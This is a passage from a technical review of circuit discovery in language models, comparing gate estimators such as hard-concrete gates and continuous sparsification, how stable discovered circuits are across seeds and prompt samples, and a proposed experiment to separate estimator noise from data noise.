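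This happens even with an exact gradient, because removing all five edges is a local minimum of the objective. In this example, the outcome depends on whether the gates start above or below 0.56, and noise matters most for gates that start near that value. Continuous sparsification is especially prone to removing the whole group when its gates start at about 0.5, as they do in several studies of frozen models. Its soft gates multiply together as the probabilities do, and it has no random draws that could reopen the whole group later. Csordás and colleagues start their sampled gates at 0.9, which gives joint mechanisms a better chance of being kept.

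Mallya and colleagues found that masks trained poorly when half the weights started out removed. This is consistent with this effect but isn't direct evidence for it, because removing half of a network's weights disrupts much more than a few joint mechanisms.

### Gates that rarely open

A component may become necessary only after its gate has closed, for example if a backup head's gate closes before the primary head's. Whether the component's gate reopens depends on how often it still receives a loss gradient.

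A hard-concrete gate with a logit of −8 is non-zero in about one draw out of 600 at the usual settings. With one draw per step and 500 steps left, it has a 44% chance of never opening again, and so of never receiving another loss gradient. A useful component can therefore be removed by chance.

Uniform gradient sampling doesn't avoid this problem. At the same logit, it leaves the gate partly open in only one in 3,000 draws. With Li and Janson's batches of 60 draws, the gate would receive a loss gradient only about once every 50 steps. The estimate is unbiased, but training may end before averaging over steps has any effect.

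Continuous sparsification has a similar problem even though it doesn't use sampling, because a gate that starts a new round with a very negative logit hardly moves even when the loss gradient is large. A deterministic threshold that uses the identity as its gradient in the backward pass is the least prone to this problem.

### How much do masks overlap across seeds?

Bhaskar and colleagues provide the most relevant measurement for sampled gates on a frozen language model, having run Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small with 12 random seeds for each of three tasks and compared all 66 pairs of circuits per task. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compared three seeds on several tasks, but its method also trains the model's weights to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) used image classifiers and built each circuit from 1,000 random deletion masks, with 40 seeds for each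 of 100 image classes.

The last column gives the IoU expected for random masks of the same sizes.

| Work | Weights | IoU across seeds | IoU by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Frozen image classifier | 0.93 | Depends on mask size |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Frozen GPT-2 small | About 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.005 to 0.015 |
| *Circuit Condensation* | Trained to concentrate the circuit | 0.53 to 0.83 | 0.003 to 0.017 |
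| *Certified Circuits* | Image classifiers | 0.97 | Depends on circuit size |

Two circuits of equal size with an IoU of 0.5 to 0.7 share 67% to 82% of their edges, and the rest depend on the seed. Sparsity and KL divergence stayed almost constant across the 12 seeds, so the edges that varied had little effect on how well the circuits worked. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components may be vital and others redundant.

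Some of the edges that change between seeds may be unnecessary. Li and Janson found circuits with a lower loss than Edge Pruning's at the same size, so Edge Pruning probably does not use every edge well. A researcher could remove the edges that appear with only a few seeds and measure the loss again. The edges were surplus if the loss hardly rises, but if it rises sharply, they were probably alternatives to edges kept with other seeds.

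Differences in circuit size can also lower the overlap. On indirect object identification, *Circuit Condensation* reports a median IoU of 0.53, but 93% of the smaller circuit's edges were also in the larger one. This implies that the larger circuit had about 1.7 times as many edges. If the circuits had been the same size and shared 93% of their edges, the IoU would have been 0.87.

Csordás and colleagues used pairs of image classes to make the masks sparser, and so possibly less stable. But they trained the classifier without dropout, which should make the masks more stable, because they expected dropout to encourage redundant solutions. They note that redundancy lowers the IoU even if a method is as stable as possible. Their seeds changed both the gate noise and the order of the data, so the remaining 7% does not measure estimator noise alone.

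Removing the gate noise does not guarantee that repeated runs will agree. The five deterministic runs in *Circuit Compositions* selected identical neurons, but Nam and colleagues also used deterministic gates, and their head labels varied widely between runs. The two studies differ in model, objective and starting conditions, so comparing them does not show why only one gave stable results.

There is even less evidence on temperature and the choice of estimator. Li and colleagues tracked how temperature affected the selected heads, but only within single runs. Like Li and Janson, they compared estimators by performance rather than by which components the masks had in common. No study appears to have changed only the gradient estimator on a frozen language model and measured the overlap between the resulting masks.

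Overlap across seeds is also a useful baseline for comparing tasks. Yu and colleagues found that DiscoGP's circuits for different grammatical agreement tasks shared 15% to 21% of their edges, and that more similar tasks tended to share more. This low overlap would be good evidence that the tasks use different circuits if two seeds on the same task shared 80% of their edges, but much weaker evidence if they shared only 25%.

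### Variation caused by the prompts

Even a perfect gradient would depend on the prompts used to calculate it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual indirect-object prompts. The effects varied widely between prompts, even though the calculation used no gates or gradient approximation.

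They then studied edge attribution patching and its variants. To measure the influence of the data, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement and repeated the whole search on each one, for three tasks and three language models. The circuits were highly unstable under nearly every change they tested, including new samples, paraphrased prompts and different ways of combining the scores.

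Resampling the prompts can change which edges a circuit keeps. Suppose two edges have average effects of 0.012 and 0.010, and each effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts. If the two effects vary independently, a sample of 100 prompts ranks the edges in the wrong order 39% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, this falls to 0.2%. Drawing more masks would not reduce this error, because it comes from the choice of prompts. Using more prompts does reduce it, but does not remove the bias of a relaxed gate.

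The estimator can nevertheless affect how sensitive a circuit is to the data. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) compared two ways of scoring edges on the same four samples of 1,000 prompts, with the same target number of edges. Both methods move the input gradually from a corrupted prompt to a clean one and add up slopes along the way. The existing method, EAP-IG, weights every step equally, while the new one, CEAP, weights each step by how much the edge's activation changes.

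For example, suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first half of the path and by 0.1 in the second, and the corresponding slopes are 0.2 and 2. EAP-IG gives a score of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.1, while CEAP gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.38. EAP-IG's error, like that of relaxed gates, comes from giving some slopes too much weight. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's. This comparison is a direct test of changing the estimator, but for attribution scores rather than learned masks.

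The circuit can also depend on the prompts. Wu and colleagues found two groups of subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small whose circuits had almost no edges in common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared the top 5% of edges for variants of the same task and found average IoUs between 0.30 and 0.66. This range overlaps with Edge Pruning's results across seeds, so an IoU of 0.6 alone is not enough to tell whether the data or the search caused a difference.

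Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to keep track of which items belong together. The circuit found for one variant of this task had a faithfulness score of only 39% on another variant, whose own circuit scored 93%. This 54-point gap was far larger than the roughly 5 points that resampling could explain, so the two circuits differed meaningfully.

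In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on a copying task. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with words grouped by how common they were in the training data. The circuits differed between groups and between repeated searches within a group, but they worked well on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

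Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs. This worked for their task, but it could fail for perfectly interchangeable heads. If two such heads are each kept in about half of the runs, a majority rule could keep both or neither, like the deterministic gates at the saddle, so the combined circuit needs to be tested separately.

### Separating estimator noise from data noise

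A controlled experiment would use one frozen model and keep the ablation value, objective, starting logits and number of training steps the same throughout. It would have three parts:

1. Fix the prompts and their order, and repeat the search with many seeds for the gate noise. Differences between these masks come from sampling. For deterministic gates, they should be close to zero.
2. Fix the seed and repeat the search on many resampled sets of prompts. Differences now come from the data. Reusing the same random numbers for the gates keeps their noise comparable.
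3. Change the estimator, and run it on the same datasets with the same seeds. Tune the learning rate separately for each estimator, then rank the components and keep the same number from every run.

Running every combination of ten seeds, ten datasets and two estimators takes 200 runs. Bhaskar and colleagues report about 45 minutes for a typical Edge Pruning run on GPT-2, so the experiment would take around 150 GPU-hours if the other estimator took about as long. The full set of runs would also show whether one estimator is more sensitive to the choice of prompts.

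Suppose masks from the same estimator have an average IoU of 0.60 across seeds. If the IoU between masks from different estimators also averages 0.60, changing the estimator has no more effect than changing the seed. If it averages only 0.35, the estimators consistently select different components. The loss on new prompts helps to show whether the difference matters. If one estimator's masks have a higher loss at the same size, its selections are worse. If the losses are equal, the estimators may be selecting different members of a redundant set.

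Repeating the first part with four times as many sampled masks per step would halve the standard deviation of the sampling noise. If noise was making the search choose slightly worse components, the overlap should rise and the loss should fall. If the heads were perfectly interchangeable, less noise would only delay the choice, and different seeds would still keep different heads.
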